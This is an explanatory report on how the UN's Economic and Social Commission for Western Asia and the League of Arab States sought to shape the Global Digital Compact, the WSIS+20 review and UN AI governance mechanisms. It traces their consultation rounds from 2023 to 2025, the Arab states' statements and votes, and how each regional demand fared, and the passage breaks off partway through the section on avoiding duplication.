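# ESCWA and the Arab Region's Input to the Global Digital Compact and UN AI Governance

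## ESCWA and the UN processes it tried to influence

The United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), based in Beirut, is the UN's regional body for the Arab world and has 21 Arab member states. From 2023 it worked with the League of Arab States, the regional organisation of Arab governments, to prepare those states for several UN negotiations on digital policy. One produced the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI). Another ended in December 2025 with a review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's older framework for internet and digital development policy. The Compact also called for two new UN mechanisms on AI. Arab governments had seats in these negotiations but ESCWA did not, so it could influence the texts only through a government or through the UN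 officials who did the preparatory work.

### Membership and mandate

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of elected member states, created the Commission on 9 August 1973 by resolution 1818 (LV). According to ECOSOC's *Establishment of an economic commission for Western Asia*, the countries that then relied on a UN office in Beirut belonged to no regional commission, and membership in one would speed their development. The Commission began work on 1 January 1974. ESCWA describes itself as the last of the five UN regional commissions to be established, after those for Europe, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Africa. It took its present name in 1985, when ECOSOC added the word "Social".

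In a 2026 call for fellowship applications, ESCWA listed 21 members. Nine are in Africa: Mauritania, Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Egypt, Sudan, Djibouti and Somalia. The other twelve are the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman), Yemen, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the State of Palestine. The League has 22 members, these 21 and Comoros. Djibouti had long belonged to the League but joined ESCWA only on 25 July 2023, when ECOSOC admitted it without a vote under resolution 2023/22, *Admission of Djibouti to membership in the Economic and Social Commission* (2023). Both membership lists differ from the list of Arab states that can vote in the UN General Assembly, because the State of Palestine is a full member of both regional bodies but only an observer in the Assembly.

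The 1973 terms of reference give the Commission modest powers. It may study economic and technological problems, collect and publish information, advise governments on request, and address recommendations directly to its members. It may not take action in respect of any country without the agreement of that country's government. It works under ECOSOC's general supervision, reports to ECOSOC every year, and must submit to it in advance any proposal that would have important effects on the world economy. It can also include non-member states, other intergovernmental organisations and accredited non-governmental organisations in a consultative capacity. The terms do not empower the Commission to negotiate or vote on General Assembly texts.

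"ESCWA" can mean either the Commission or its secretariat. The Commission consists of the member governments, which meet at ministerial level every two years and have specialised committees under them, including one on technology. The secretariat consists of UN staff whom the Secretary-General appoints. The secretariat did most of the digital work, convening the meetings, writing papers and sending them to UN bodies. A submission under ESCWA's name is therefore primarily a paper by UN officials, and is not enough to show that 21 governments agreed to its contents.

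ESCWA describes the role more ambitiously in *Driving inclusive social transformation*, a fact sheet for ECOSOC. It commits to ensuring that regional priorities are articulated and "collective positions forged", and cites its preparations for the UN's fourth conference on financing for development as an example. ESCWA also coordinates UN agencies in the region. *Triennial review of the implementation of recommendations made by the Committee* (2026), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), counted ten inter-agency coalitions for the Arab states, of which ESCWA leads or co-leads four. It co-leads the one on digital connectivity with the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and leads the one on data and AI tools alone.

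The five commissions share a small office in New York, the UN Regional Commissions New York Office. Its director spoke for all of them in a General Assembly committee debate in October 2025, according to the office's *Regional Commissions New York Office Director addresses the UN General Assembly* (2025). This allows the commissions to be heard but does not give them a role in drafting.

### The League and the Arab Group

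The League is not part of the UN, and its decision-making bodies are made up of governments. The Arab Telecommunications and Information Council of Ministers is the one responsible for digital policy. The League's Economic and Social Council, which is unrelated to the UN's ECOSOC, and the summit of heads of state rank above it. When these bodies approve a text, Arab governments have approved it. The ESCWA secretariat cannot give that approval on the governments' behalf.

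In UN negotiations, the Arab states often act through the Arab Group, a bloc in which one member speaks for all. The states' diplomatic missions run the Group. ESCWA can give them a paper, but the diplomats answer to their governments and decide what to do with it. ESCWA's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit*, a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), says that Arab missions introduced at the UN the recommendations from ESCWA's May 2024 consultations.

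### The Global Digital Compact, 2021–2024

Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed the Compact in his 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda* (A/75/982). The report responded to resolution 75/1, a declaration for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary in which member states had committed themselves to a shared vision of digital cooperation. The Compact then became one of the texts for the 2024 Summit of the Future, which member states prepared for under resolution 76/307.

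Guterres set out his proposals in a policy brief of 25 April 2023, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). It listed principles, objectives and actions for an "open, free, secure and human-centred digital future", and he wanted companies and civil society involved as well as governments. Meanwhile, Ambassadors Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Claver Gatete of Rwanda were running informal consultations as co-facilitators, the diplomats who steer a UN negotiation and draft its text. They held thematic "deep dives" in the spring. In their letter of 1 September, which appears in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2023), they reported engaging with thousands of representatives of UN institutions, universities, business, the technical community and civil society.

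As a regional commission, ESCWA could contribute to both strands by sending material to the officials preparing the policy brief and taking part in the consultations. In its annual report to the CSTD, ESCWA wrote that it had "contributed significantly" to the brief through more than three years of work with its partners, its member states and the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and that it had secured a "footprint" for the Arab region. This is ESCWA's own assessment, and it did not identify any passage of the brief that originated with the commission.

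Opportunities to influence the Compact narrowed in 2024, when co-facilitators wrote the drafts and governments negotiated them, often in blocs. The final decision lay with the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote but texts of this kind normally pass by consensus. A bloc that dislikes a paragraph therefore has good reason to object early and together, which is much of the argument for a common Arab position. The Assembly adopted the Compact in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, in resolution 79/1, as cited in ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents*.

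### The WSIS+20 review, 2024–2025

WSIS is two decades older. The General Assembly endorsed the summit in resolution 56/183 of 21 December 2001, and it met in two phases. The Geneva meeting of 10–12 December 2003 adopted a declaration of principles and a plan of action. The Tunis meeting of 16–18 November 2005 adopted the Tunis Agenda, which covers financing, follow-up and internet governance and led to the annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The Geneva plan divided the work into eleven "action lines", numbered C1 to C11, on subjects such as infrastructure, skills, online public services and international cooperation. UN agencies facilitate each one.

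In 2015 the Assembly renewed the arrangement for ten years (resolution 70/125), so it came up for review in 2025. In resolution 2023/3, ECOSOC asked the CSTD, an intergovernmental commission of 43 member states, to discuss twenty years of progress and report through ECOSOC to the Assembly. The CSTD secretariat gathered written contributions on a standard template, with a deadline of 15 November 2024, and the commission discussed this progress at its session of 7–11 April 2025.

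A body like ESCWA was assured of a chance to contribute to this review. The template was for each organisation to report its record on WSIS and make recommendations about the future, and ESCWA responded at length. It had also agreed with the CSTD to convene consultative meetings in the Arab region. The CSTD prepared the review but did not decide its outcome. The outcome was again a General Assembly text, which governments negotiated in New York and concluded in December 2025.

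### Why the two tracks ran together

The Compact covered much of the same ground as WSIS, and many governments feared that the UN would duplicate existing work. According to the co-facilitators' letter of September 2023, participants stressed the roles of the IGF, ITU, WSIS and several UN agencies, referred to the importance of the Tunis Agenda, and wanted a Compact that did not duplicate existing forums. They also saw gaps that the existing bodies had not filled, but the letter does not settle which work would fill those gaps and which would be duplication.

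The worry was partly practical. Two frameworks could mean two sets of commitments and two rounds of reporting, which would burden a small ministry. Timing mattered too, because whatever governments settled in the Compact in 2024 would already be agreed language when they reached the WSIS review a year later. A state that cared about the Tunis Agenda therefore needed to take part in the Compact negotiations as well. So ESCWA and the League put both subjects on the programme of the same consultations in May 2024.

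After the Compact's adoption, ITU drew up a matrix matching the Compact's commitments to the WSIS action lines. The commitment to bring all schools and hospitals online, for example, corresponds to the lines on infrastructure, access to information, skills, e-health and e-learning, among others. Support for the IGF corresponds to all eleven lines. The Compact and the action lines clearly cover many of the same subjects, though the matrix matches them loosely, linking many commitments to nearly every line. This overlap does not prove that the follow-up processes are redundant. ITU also had an interest in the result, because it helps run the annual WSIS Forum and presents WSIS as the existing framework for carrying out the Compact's commitments.

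ESCWA had a similar interest. By its own account it co-facilitates action lines C1, C7 and C11 globally and every action line in the Arab region, and much of its digital mandate is based on WSIS. When it warned against duplication, it may well have been relaying Arab governments' views, but it was also defending the framework that gives it a role.

### AI governance, from 2023

The third track grew out of the first. In his 2023 policy brief, Guterres described AI as the clearest case of technology outpacing the institutions meant to govern it. He noted that more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed and called for a global conversation to align them. By September, the co-facilitators were calling AI an emerging key issue for the Compact.

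That same year the Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked into 2024. Its procedure had little in common with the other two tracks. Experts chosen by the Secretary-General wrote the recommendations, and no government had to vote on them. Outsiders could try to persuade the experts but had no negotiating bloc to work through.

In the Compact, member states called for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss policy. Member states still had to negotiate the terms of both in the General Assembly, so the Arab missions again had a direct say, while ESCWA could influence the terms indirectly.

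### The Arab Digital Agenda

When ESCWA entered these processes, it had already spent several years drafting a regional digital strategy, published in English as the *Arab Digital Agenda 2023-2033* (2024). An earlier regional plan, from 2005, contained fully described projects that were never carried out because they lacked approval and money. Arab ministers approved a strategy in 2007, but nobody followed up on its implementation, and it lapsed in 2012.

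This time ESCWA started with the method, proposing in 2019 that the strategy have measurable goals, regular updates and a standing partnership with the League. Arab ministers accepted the detailed version in December 2020. ESCWA's staff and consultants wrote the drafts, and a League working group with an Egyptian chair guided the drafting. Officials from the 21 Arab countries that now make up ESCWA took part. The last large consultation took place in Dubai on 25–27 October 2022.

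The Agenda then went through three stages of approval in the League. The telecommunications ministers approved it at their meeting in Egypt on 22–23 January 2023 (the preface to the English edition gives the date as January 2022, evidently an error). The League's Economic and Social Council followed in February and the heads of state in May. UN staff largely wrote the Agenda, but it owes its political weight to the Arab governments' adoption of it as their own.

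It has 35 goals in five clusters:

| Cluster | Goals |
|---|---|
| National, regional and international strategic frameworks | 2 |
| Infrastructure, governance and the legal environment | 8 |
| Digital economy, employment and trade | 12 |
| Digital transformation and social inclusion | 9 |
| Culture and media | 4 |

Progress on the goals is to be measured by 85 indicators, 61 of which depend on reviews that the Arab countries carry out themselves. Some states in the region compete for the top places in world rankings, while others are among the least developed countries. The drafters therefore defined many of the targets as improvements on each country's own starting point, and set a single figure for all countries in only some.

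The timing was good for the UN talks because the heads of state endorsed the Agenda while the Compact was still in informal consultation, months before governments began negotiating drafts. ESCWA had also held special sessions on the Compact during the meetings to draft the Agenda. Arab diplomats could now cite goals that their own heads of state had accepted on affordable broadband, rural access, women's use of the internet, personal data and cybersecurity.

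None of the Agenda's 35 goals is devoted to AI, and its measurement model includes only one AI indicator, the number of Arab countries with a national AI policy or plan. The Agenda sets out what Arab governments should do at home and with one another. The negotiators in New York had to decide what the UN should do, which bodies should do it and who should pay for it. Arab governments needed a position on those questions, and the goals did not provide one.

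## How the Arab consultations worked

ESCWA and the League held their first joint consultation on the Compact and the WSIS review in Dubai in May 2024. Groups in the region had already been trying to influence the Compact for more than a year. During 2023, internet governance forums, the League's delegation in New York and a group of eight governments each gave their views to UN bodies through a different channel.

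### The first attempts, in 2023

The widest of these efforts ran through the Arab IGF, which ESCWA and the League set up in 2012 as the regional counterpart of the global forum. *The Arab Mosaic* (Chaya, 2023) describes a series of online meetings and workshops for governments, companies, academics, civil society and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running). They included a session with the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Chafic Chaya was an insider who had served on the Arab IGF's task force for the submission and on the Lebanese IGF's advisory group. He works for RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East.

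By his account, both forums sent submissions to the UN before the deadline of 30 April 2023. The Lebanon IGF (2022) had promised in its report on the previous year's meeting to pass its recommendations on to the Compact process. But neither submission appears in the UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, which lists well over a hundred, including papers from the Italian, Colombian and Chinese IGFs. The list may be incomplete, or the forums may have used another channel.

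The list has nothing from ESCWA, the League or any individual Arab government either, and neither ESCWA nor the League appears to have published a submission elsewhere. The list does include one paper from the Group of 77 (G77) and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, which many Arab states belong to.

The League's delegation to the UN raised concerns about procedure and substance. Chaya reported that the Arab Group wanted more time for talks between delegations and a clearer connection between the Compact and other forums, such as WSIS and the IGF. The delegation also wanted the Compact to avoid topics that were already contested and concentrate on others, such as the digital divide and investment in infrastructure. Chaya added that some Arab governments joined consultations readily, while others raised concerns about the Compact. The governments were still looking for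 a unified position.

In June 2023 Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and the UAE also sent a joint paper on harmonising the Compact with WSIS to ITU's governing council in Geneva. ITU posted it as *Multi-country contribution* (2023). ESCWA was not a sponsor.

### Dubai, May 2024

The UAE's telecommunications regulator hosted both the closed and open parts of the Dubai conference. ESCWA's announcement, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Arab consultations on WSIS+20 review and Global Digital Compact processes* (2024), listed three closed meetings. Two were for League working groups, one on the Arab technology strategy and one on internet issues. The third was a workshop to align the UAE's national digital agenda with the regional one.

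The open part was a 90-minute session in English on 22 May, according to UNCTAD's *CSTD consultation in West Asia* (2024). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, provides the CSTD's secretariat. It counted 65 people in the room and 50 online in its *Report on CSTD consultation in West Asia* (2024). UNCTAD has two versions of this report, which differ on the organiser. One names ESCWA and the League, in cooperation with the CSTD, and the other names the CSTD, in collaboration with them. The likely explanation is that ESCWA and the League ran the conference, and the CSTD used 90 minutes of it for its own regional consultation, the first in a series.

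The organisers wanted to hear from governments, Arab organisations, business, universities and funding agencies. Twelve people spoke besides the chair. Four were officials from the UAE, Egypt, Morocco and Libya, and most of the others came from internet and technology organisations, such as the Lebanese Internet Governance Forum and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. None of the twelve came from a university or a human rights group. UNCTAD did not break down the 115 participants by country or sector, so the audience may have been more varied than the speakers.

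Ana Cristina das Neves of Portugal, a vice-chair of the CSTD, chaired the session and put four questions to them:

1. How had the WSIS vision of a people-centred information society evolved over twenty years?
2. How had the WSIS process helped the Arab region?
3. How would AI and other new technologies affect development?
4. What would improve international cooperation on these technologies?

None of the questions mentioned the Compact, although it was in the conference's title and governments were negotiating it at the time. If there was any detailed work on the Compact's text, it must have taken place in the closed meetings.

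UNCTAD's record summarises each speaker's remarks but contains no agreed conclusions. Speakers broadly praised WSIS and complained about unequal access and lack of money. The organisers expected the conference to set out the region's agreed views on the Compact, the WSIS review and the Summit of the Future in a separate text, the "first edition of a negotiated document". They planned to present it in Geneva on 29 May, a week later.

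### The later rounds

Four more meetings followed, and by the time of the first one governments had already adopted the Compact.

| Meeting | Date | Setting | Stage of the UN talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 22 May 2024 | Regional conference with an open CSTD session | Governments were negotiating the Compact |
| Riyadh | 17 December 2024 | Session at the global IGF | A month after the CSTD's deadline for written input on WSIS |
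| Amman | 23–26 February 2025 | Session within a four-day regional forum | Six weeks before the CSTD discussed WSIS |
| Lillestrøm, Norway | 26 June 2025 | Session at the global IGF | Six days after an "elements paper" for the WSIS+20 text |
| Dubai | Probably 2025 | Regional conference | WSIS+20 review probably still under way |

The Riyadh meeting was a 90-minute session. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) did not describe it as a consultation round on its programme page, but ESCWA counted it as the second round, after Dubai, in its programme for the Amman forum. The official captions, published as the IGF's *Open Forum on Digital Cooperation in the Arab Region* (2024), are rough in places and omit an opening in Arabic, but they show broadly how the session worked. Part of it was a briefing, in which the moderator, ESCWA's chief of ICT policies Ayman El-Sherbiny, had a Kuwaiti expert,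 Qusai AlShatti, explain the Compact's five objectives. El-Sherbiny then asked for advice on how the UN should organise the follow-up: "What would you give me that I can bring to that design phase". The answers were general, mostly about strengthening the IGF and avoiding duplication, and nobody worked through a draft.

The Amman round was part of a much larger forum that combined the Arab IGF with a regional WSIS forum and a conference on the Arab Digital Agenda. This merger grew out of consultative meetings in 2020 and 2021. ESCWA had planned to hold the Arab IGF in November 2024 but postponed it because of what El-Sherbiny called "political tensions and the conflicts". According to ESCWA's *The second edition of the Digital Cooperation and Development Forum* (2025), all stakeholders could register, and there was interpretation between Arabic and English. ESCWA also issued two "open calls"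 for session proposals, though it sent them to its main partners and key stakeholders.

The consultation was one session of the forum. Its programme listed thirteen speakers: five UN officials, Neves of the CSTD, four government officials from Egypt, Tunisia and the UAE, and three people from outside government. The session's aims included "key messages and recommendations", and ESCWA expected an outcome document from the forum as a whole. ESCWA's intergovernmental technology committee met immediately afterwards, so officials had an early chance to take up the results.

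ESCWA and the League described the June 2025 session as the "fifth round". According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #24 Open Forum on Digital Cooperation in the Arab Region* (2025), the session was meant to "help shape a unified Arab position regarding the WSIS+20 review", so the organisers still considered the position unfinished thirteen months after the first Dubai conference. The session was still in time for the drafting. The review's co-facilitators had issued their elements paper on 20 June, and ITU (2025) reported that they later extended the deadline for comments to 25 July.

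The second Dubai conference is harder to date. The Arab Federation for Digital Economy, which took part, called it the fourth conference and the fourth round but gave no date. Suela Janina, Albania's ambassador to the UN and one of the two WSIS+20 co-facilitators, attended, as did Neves and the deputy head of ITU. If the organisers numbered the rounds in order, the conference fell between the Amman forum and 26 June 2025. However, they wrote the "fifth round" description before the June session and may have counted a conference they later postponed. The date matters because participants could have responded to a text, with one of its drafters in the room, only after 20 June, and could have offered only general advice before then.

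### Routes to Geneva and New York

The CSTD's route was the most formal. The CSTD drew on UNCTAD's record of the first Dubai session to prepare a synthesis report for the review. This route guaranteed that UN officials would receive the speakers' views, but each stage on the way to the General Assembly condensed those views further and mixed them with views from other regions.

ESCWA also wrote to the CSTD directly. Its submission on twenty years of WSIS was due a month before the Riyadh session, so only the first Dubai conference, of the five rounds, could have informed it. In a later paper covering the rest of the period, *Contribution to the annual report on "Progress made in 2025"* (2026), ESCWA wrote that it had led the Arab consultations and taken part in the July 2025 WSIS event in Geneva, but it did not list the rounds or provide an outcome document.

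The negotiated document planned for May 2024 would have been the clearest statement of a common Arab position. No published copy appears to exist, and ESCWA did not include it among the publications that its submission to the CSTD listed as helpful to the review. Several passages of the submission open with words such as "Acknowledging" and "Highlighting", which are typical of negotiated texts and unlike the reporting around them. ESCWA may have copied these passages from whatever the Dubai meetings agreed, though it did not give a source for them.

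The Arab missions were the most important route to the UN. In the same submission, ESCWA credited them with introducing the Dubai recommendations there. But it did not identify the missions or the recommendations, or say when or at which meeting the missions introduced them. Without the Dubai document, nobody outside the process can compare the recommendations with what Arab diplomats proposed in New York.

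Some participants also addressed the UN directly. The Lebanon IGF, whose coordinator had spoken in Dubai, later sent the UN its own comments on the "zero draft", the first full draft of the WSIS+20 outcome. Majed Al Mesmar, head of the UAE regulator that hosted both Dubai conferences, delivered his country's statement at the General Assembly's review meeting on 17 December 2025. The statement, as published by the UAE Mission to the UN (2025), endorsed the one Iraq had made for the G77 and China. Arab governments could therefore put regional concerns into a G77 position without a separate Arab Group statement, which makes the effect of the consultations harder to trace.

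The consultations also had two minor outlets. The Amman forum was one of several meetings held to prepare for the 2025 Arab Forum for Sustainable Development, according to a United Nations (2025) document for its annual high-level political forum in New York. ITU (2025) named ESCWA as a partner in a side event at the December review. Neither outlet gave ESCWA a part in drafting the outcome.

### Timing

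After governments adopted the Compact, ESCWA said in New York that it had worked "for the past two years" to have Arab interests reflected in it. Some evidence supports this. A consultative conference in late 2022 included a special session with the technology envoy's office, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2022). The Arab IGF's consultations followed in early 2023. Ahead of the September 2024 summit, eTrade for all's *Chasing the promise of digital technologies for a more equal and sustainable world* reported that ESCWA had also held a high-level dialogue on the region's position at the Arab Forum for Sustainable Development.

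These meetings show that ESCWA was engaged early, but none is known to have produced an agreed Arab text. The conference meant to produce one came late, in Dubai in late May 2024. Governments were already commenting on the co-facilitators' proposed structure for the Compact on 29 February, when the UAE Mission to the UN supported the proposal and aligned itself with the G77 and a group of small states. The wording could still be changed in late May, four months before adoption, but a regional position would have had more influence before the co-facilitators settled on a structure.

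Ahmad Farag of Egypt's national telecommunications regulator made much the same point at the June 2025 session. He argued that Arab influence had to begin with the drafting, because waiting until final approval was too late. This account comes from a machine-generated summary by Digital Watch (2025), which is a reasonable guide to the arguments but not to the exact words.

### Outreach and representation

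Other speakers in June criticised how the region involved people outside government. Hadia Elminiawi, an expert at the same Egyptian regulator who also held posts at ICANN, knew nothing about the regional working groups and blamed poor outreach. She argued that Arab states contributed well to talks between governments but that other groups were always absent. Chaya objected that many national digital strategies in the region centred on government and gave others no way to contribute, though he thought the Arab Digital Agenda could help correct this.

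The speaker lists support the complaint about outreach. ESCWA and the League planned the same six speakers for the Riyadh and June 2025 sessions, including Chaya and AlShatti, who had also spoken in Dubai. The June panel changed before the session, but the core group remained small. One participant in Riyadh had complained that the institutions that would have to teach digital skills were absent: "We don't have one single university sitting in the room".

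Charles Sha'ban, who chaired the Arab IGF's advisory committee, wanted a permanent secretariat and stable funding. He also observed that some governments had become less active. The forum has depended on money and in-kind help from its partners. It met every year from 2012 to 2015, with a peak of about 800 participants in Algiers in 2013. It did not meet again until 2020, when 150 people took part. About 600 joined the hybrid meeting in 2021.

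El-Sherbiny answered only some of these points. In June he presented the combined regional forum and the Arab Digital Agenda's indicators as signs of progress. Digital Watch's summary has no direct reply from him on outreach or late entry into drafting. In Riyadh, when a Microsoft employee complained of "a clear lack of coordination" among Arab countries, he agreed and pointed to the Agenda's aim of harmonising their laws. He also assured participants that ESCWA was involving young people, but he did not respond to the remark about universities.

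In Riyadh, Christine Arida of Egypt's regulator, who had long headed the Arab IGF's secretariat, said that one of the forum's biggest challenges was linking its work to the discussions within the Arab Group and among Arab governments. The consultations drew mainly on telecommunications regulators, technology ministries and internet organisations, while diplomats conducted the negotiations. Of the thirteen speakers named for the Amman round, only one, Egypt's assistant foreign minister Amr Aljowaily, came from a foreign ministry. A member of the Arab IGF's advisory committee suggested in Riyadh that people in each country should brief their own government, so that its negotiators would arrive in New York "armed with this information". The member added that some countries already did this, but that it was not yet common in the region.

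## What the consultations asked for and what the UN adopted

ESCWA gave its fullest account of what it wanted from the UN in its submission to the CSTD for the April 2025 session. Its main recommendations were:

1. Extend WSIS for another 10 to 15 years, with periodic reviews.
2. Make old and new UN digital processes work together, without duplicate frameworks or institutions.
3. Complete the parts of the Tunis Agenda on financing and internet governance.
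4. Write in a duty to respect each society's cultural, religious and ethical principles, "without imposing any concepts that do not align with them".
5. Encourage technology transfer from developed to developing countries.
6. Take account of national data privacy and sovereignty.
7. Use the regional commissions to follow up and review the Compact.

ESCWA also wanted training suited to the region and wanted WSIS to expand to cover research, innovation and small businesses. It wrote that the Tunis Agenda items on financing and internet governance "have only been partially implemented", but it did not propose a particular fund, an amount of money or a body to make internet policy.

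The submission was due almost two months after governments adopted the Compact, so it could influence only the WSIS review. Anything the Arab missions took from Dubai to New York in May 2024 could in principle have influenced both the Compact and the review text.

### Whether the demands came from Dubai

Some passages of ESCWA's submission read as if they were negotiated, and UNCTAD's record of the open session in Dubai can be used to check, in part, whether they came from the consultations. Speakers at the session talked repeatedly about money, and some raised technology gaps and data protection. Humaid Al-Basti of the UAE's regulator argued that WSIS had adapted to technologies it originally left out, which is also ESCWA's main argument for extending WSIS.

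But the record contains no proposal to extend WSIS for a set number of years, and no mention of duplicate institutions, religious principles or a role for regional commissions in following up the Compact. Those points may have come from the closed League meetings, or ESCWA's staff may have added them later, so the link to Dubai is an inference. The link is weakest for the role of regional commissions. ESCWA recommended that role twice in nearly the same words and justified it by its own "knowledge, experience and leadership", which suggests that the secretariat wrote the recommendation.

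### What speakers said in Dubai

The most common complaint was about money. Belaid Nouar of Morocco's digital ministry wanted financial governance reformed so that wealth would stop flowing from poor countries to rich ones. He thought poor countries would need donors' help to enter the IT industry. He also observed that many Arab countries consume digital technology but do not produce it, a problem that better internet access alone would not solve.

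Abdurraouf Elbibas of Libya's General Information Authority described a gap between the south and north of his country and asked for more funding for local skills and infrastructure. Another speaker said that discussions of new IT funds for the region had produced no tangible results. A third said that a fund set up in 2014 for small and medium-sized businesses had identified only a few profitable projects.

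Ahmad Said, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister, stressed progress on access and affordability and described programmes to connect Egypt's poorest villages and people with disabilities. He too saw a shortage of resources, and said new technologies were disrupting existing regulation.

Mohamed Ben Amor, head of the intergovernmental Arab ICT Organization, said that half of the Arab countries had no data protection policy and that data governance favoured rich countries. His first point complicates ESCWA's demand on data sovereignty, because a government without data protection rules gains little when the UN recognises its authority over data.

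The speakers disagreed about whether the digital gap was growing. Ben Amor spoke of widening gaps in access, though UNCTAD recorded no figures from him. Qusai AlShatti of Kuwait replied that the gap between North and South had not increased and had closed in many areas. He had earlier said that internet access had risen from 50% to 98% in several Arab countries. They may have been talking about different things, since AlShatti's figures measure connections and Ben Amor was also concerned with who profits from the information society. AlShatti accepted that large differences remained among Arab countries, and Chafic Chaya contrasted Saudi Arabia and the UAE with neighbours that had benefited less.

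### What Arab states said in New York

The UAE's statement of 29 February 2024 on the Compact's proposed structure had little in common with ESCWA's later list. The UAE Mission to the UN asked for protection of women, children and young people online, access for people with disabilities, cooperation with companies and academics, and accountability in the follow-up. It did not mention sovereignty, the Tunis Agenda, technology transfer or religious principles.

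The G77 statement that the UAE endorsed asked for a clear reference to WSIS and its outcome documents in the preamble, as did Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). By 16 May, six days before the Dubai session, the G77 was already responding to a revised draft, which it praised for being much shorter (Group of 77, 2024).

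The Arab Group's position is harder to trace. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that Saudi Arabia spoke on the group's behalf about the UN's scientific panel on AI, but no similar statement on the text of the Compact appears to be public. Chaya's account of the concerns the League's delegation raised in 2023 is the best evidence of a common position, and it predates the drafts.

Some Arab governments gave their views on the Compact in a debate on 7 October 2024, after its adoption. The record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) shows that Egypt welcomed the Compact but regretted that governments had not agreed on more flexible intellectual property rules, which could have helped developing countries build digital industries. Syria complained that the Compact did not mention unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council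 authorization. It said these measures affected information technology and technology transfer.

Pakistan spoke in the same debate for a "like-minded group" of 16 countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The group objected that the co-facilitators had issued one draft after another, when it wanted governments to negotiate line by line. It also regretted that the Pact did not mention non-interference in internal affairs.

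The closest match to ESCWA's submission came a year later from Iraq, which chaired the G77 in 2025. In the Group of 77's *General comments by the delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025), on the first full draft of the WSIS+20 outcome, Iraq asserted states' right to regulate their digital domains and called for respect for "cultural, linguistic, and ethical diversity". It described part of the Tunis Agenda's programme for internet governance as "unfinished business", asked for help with developing countries' financial difficulties, and repeated the like-minded group's request for negotiations on the text itself.

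Iraq is a member of ESCWA, but it was speaking for the G77, a bloc of more than 130 countries. The overlap shows that ESCWA's concerns were common among developing countries, not that the G77 took them from ESCWA.

### How Arab states voted on the Pact

No Arab state voted for or against the Compact, because the General Assembly adopted the whole Pact for the Future without a vote on 22 September 2024. Just beforehand, the Assembly voted on a Russian proposal to add a statement that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, along with a passage on avoiding duplication, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* (2024).

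The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Its motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) shows that the League's members divided as follows:

| Vote on the motion to set the amendment aside | League members |
|---|---|
| In favour (14) | Bahrain, Comoros, Djibouti, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Qatar, Tunisia, UAE, Yemen |
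| Against (2) | Sudan, Syria |
| Abstained (4) | Algeria, Iraq, Oman, Saudi Arabia |
| Not listed (1) | Somalia |

The State of Palestine, the League's remaining member, has no vote in the Assembly. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reported that Syria had also co-sponsored the amendment.

The Gulf monarchies split four to two. The five Arab members of the like-minded group split three ways, although they later shared a statement criticising the Pact. A government that supported sovereignty might still have voted for the motion to save a text that had taken many months to negotiate, or to support the African Group. But the Arab states did not act together on the amendment, even though it dealt with sovereignty and duplication, two subjects close to those on ESCWA's list.

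The WSIS review has no equivalent record. The UN General Assembly adopted the review's outcome without a vote on 17 December 2025, according to its *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

### How each demand fared

The third demand appears twice in this table because governments treated financing and internet governance differently.

| ESCWA's demand | Result | What governments agreed |
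|---|---|---|
| Extend WSIS, with reviews | Met in substance | WSIS continues, with regular reviews |
| Avoid duplication | Partly met | A joint road map for WSIS and the Compact, but also two new AI mechanisms |
| Complete Tunis items on financing | Partly met | A task force, due to report in 2027 |
| Complete Tunis items on internet governance | Partly met | A permanent IGF |
| Respect cultural, religious and ethical principles | Partly met at most | Continuation of older WSIS commitments on cultural diversity |
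| Transfer technology | Partly met | Language that the US and UK read as voluntary |
| Protect data privacy and sovereignty | Partly met | Commitments on data governance, but not enough on sovereignty for some states |
| Use regional commissions to follow up the Compact | Largely unmet | The main tasks went to other UN bodies |

#### Extending WSIS

The 2025 outcome kept the structure of WSIS, according to the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states. *WSIS+20 Outcomes*, by the Christian communication organisation WACC, lists reviews every two years and further high-level meetings. This is close to what ESCWA wanted.

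Many others also defended WSIS. In February 2024 Brazil wanted to base the Compact on the Geneva and Tunis texts, according to Digital Watch's AI-generated summary, *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)*. After the adoption, Australia argued that the Compact would work best in line with WSIS and the IGF. Because support was so broad, the continuation of WSIS is not evidence of Arab influence.

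#### Avoiding duplication

In the WSIS+20 outcome, governments asked the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates UN agencies' work on WSIS, to present a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact to the CSTD in 2026. In the text that ITU reproduces, they called for an approach that "avoids duplication and maximizes synergies", which is almost exactly what ESCWA requested.

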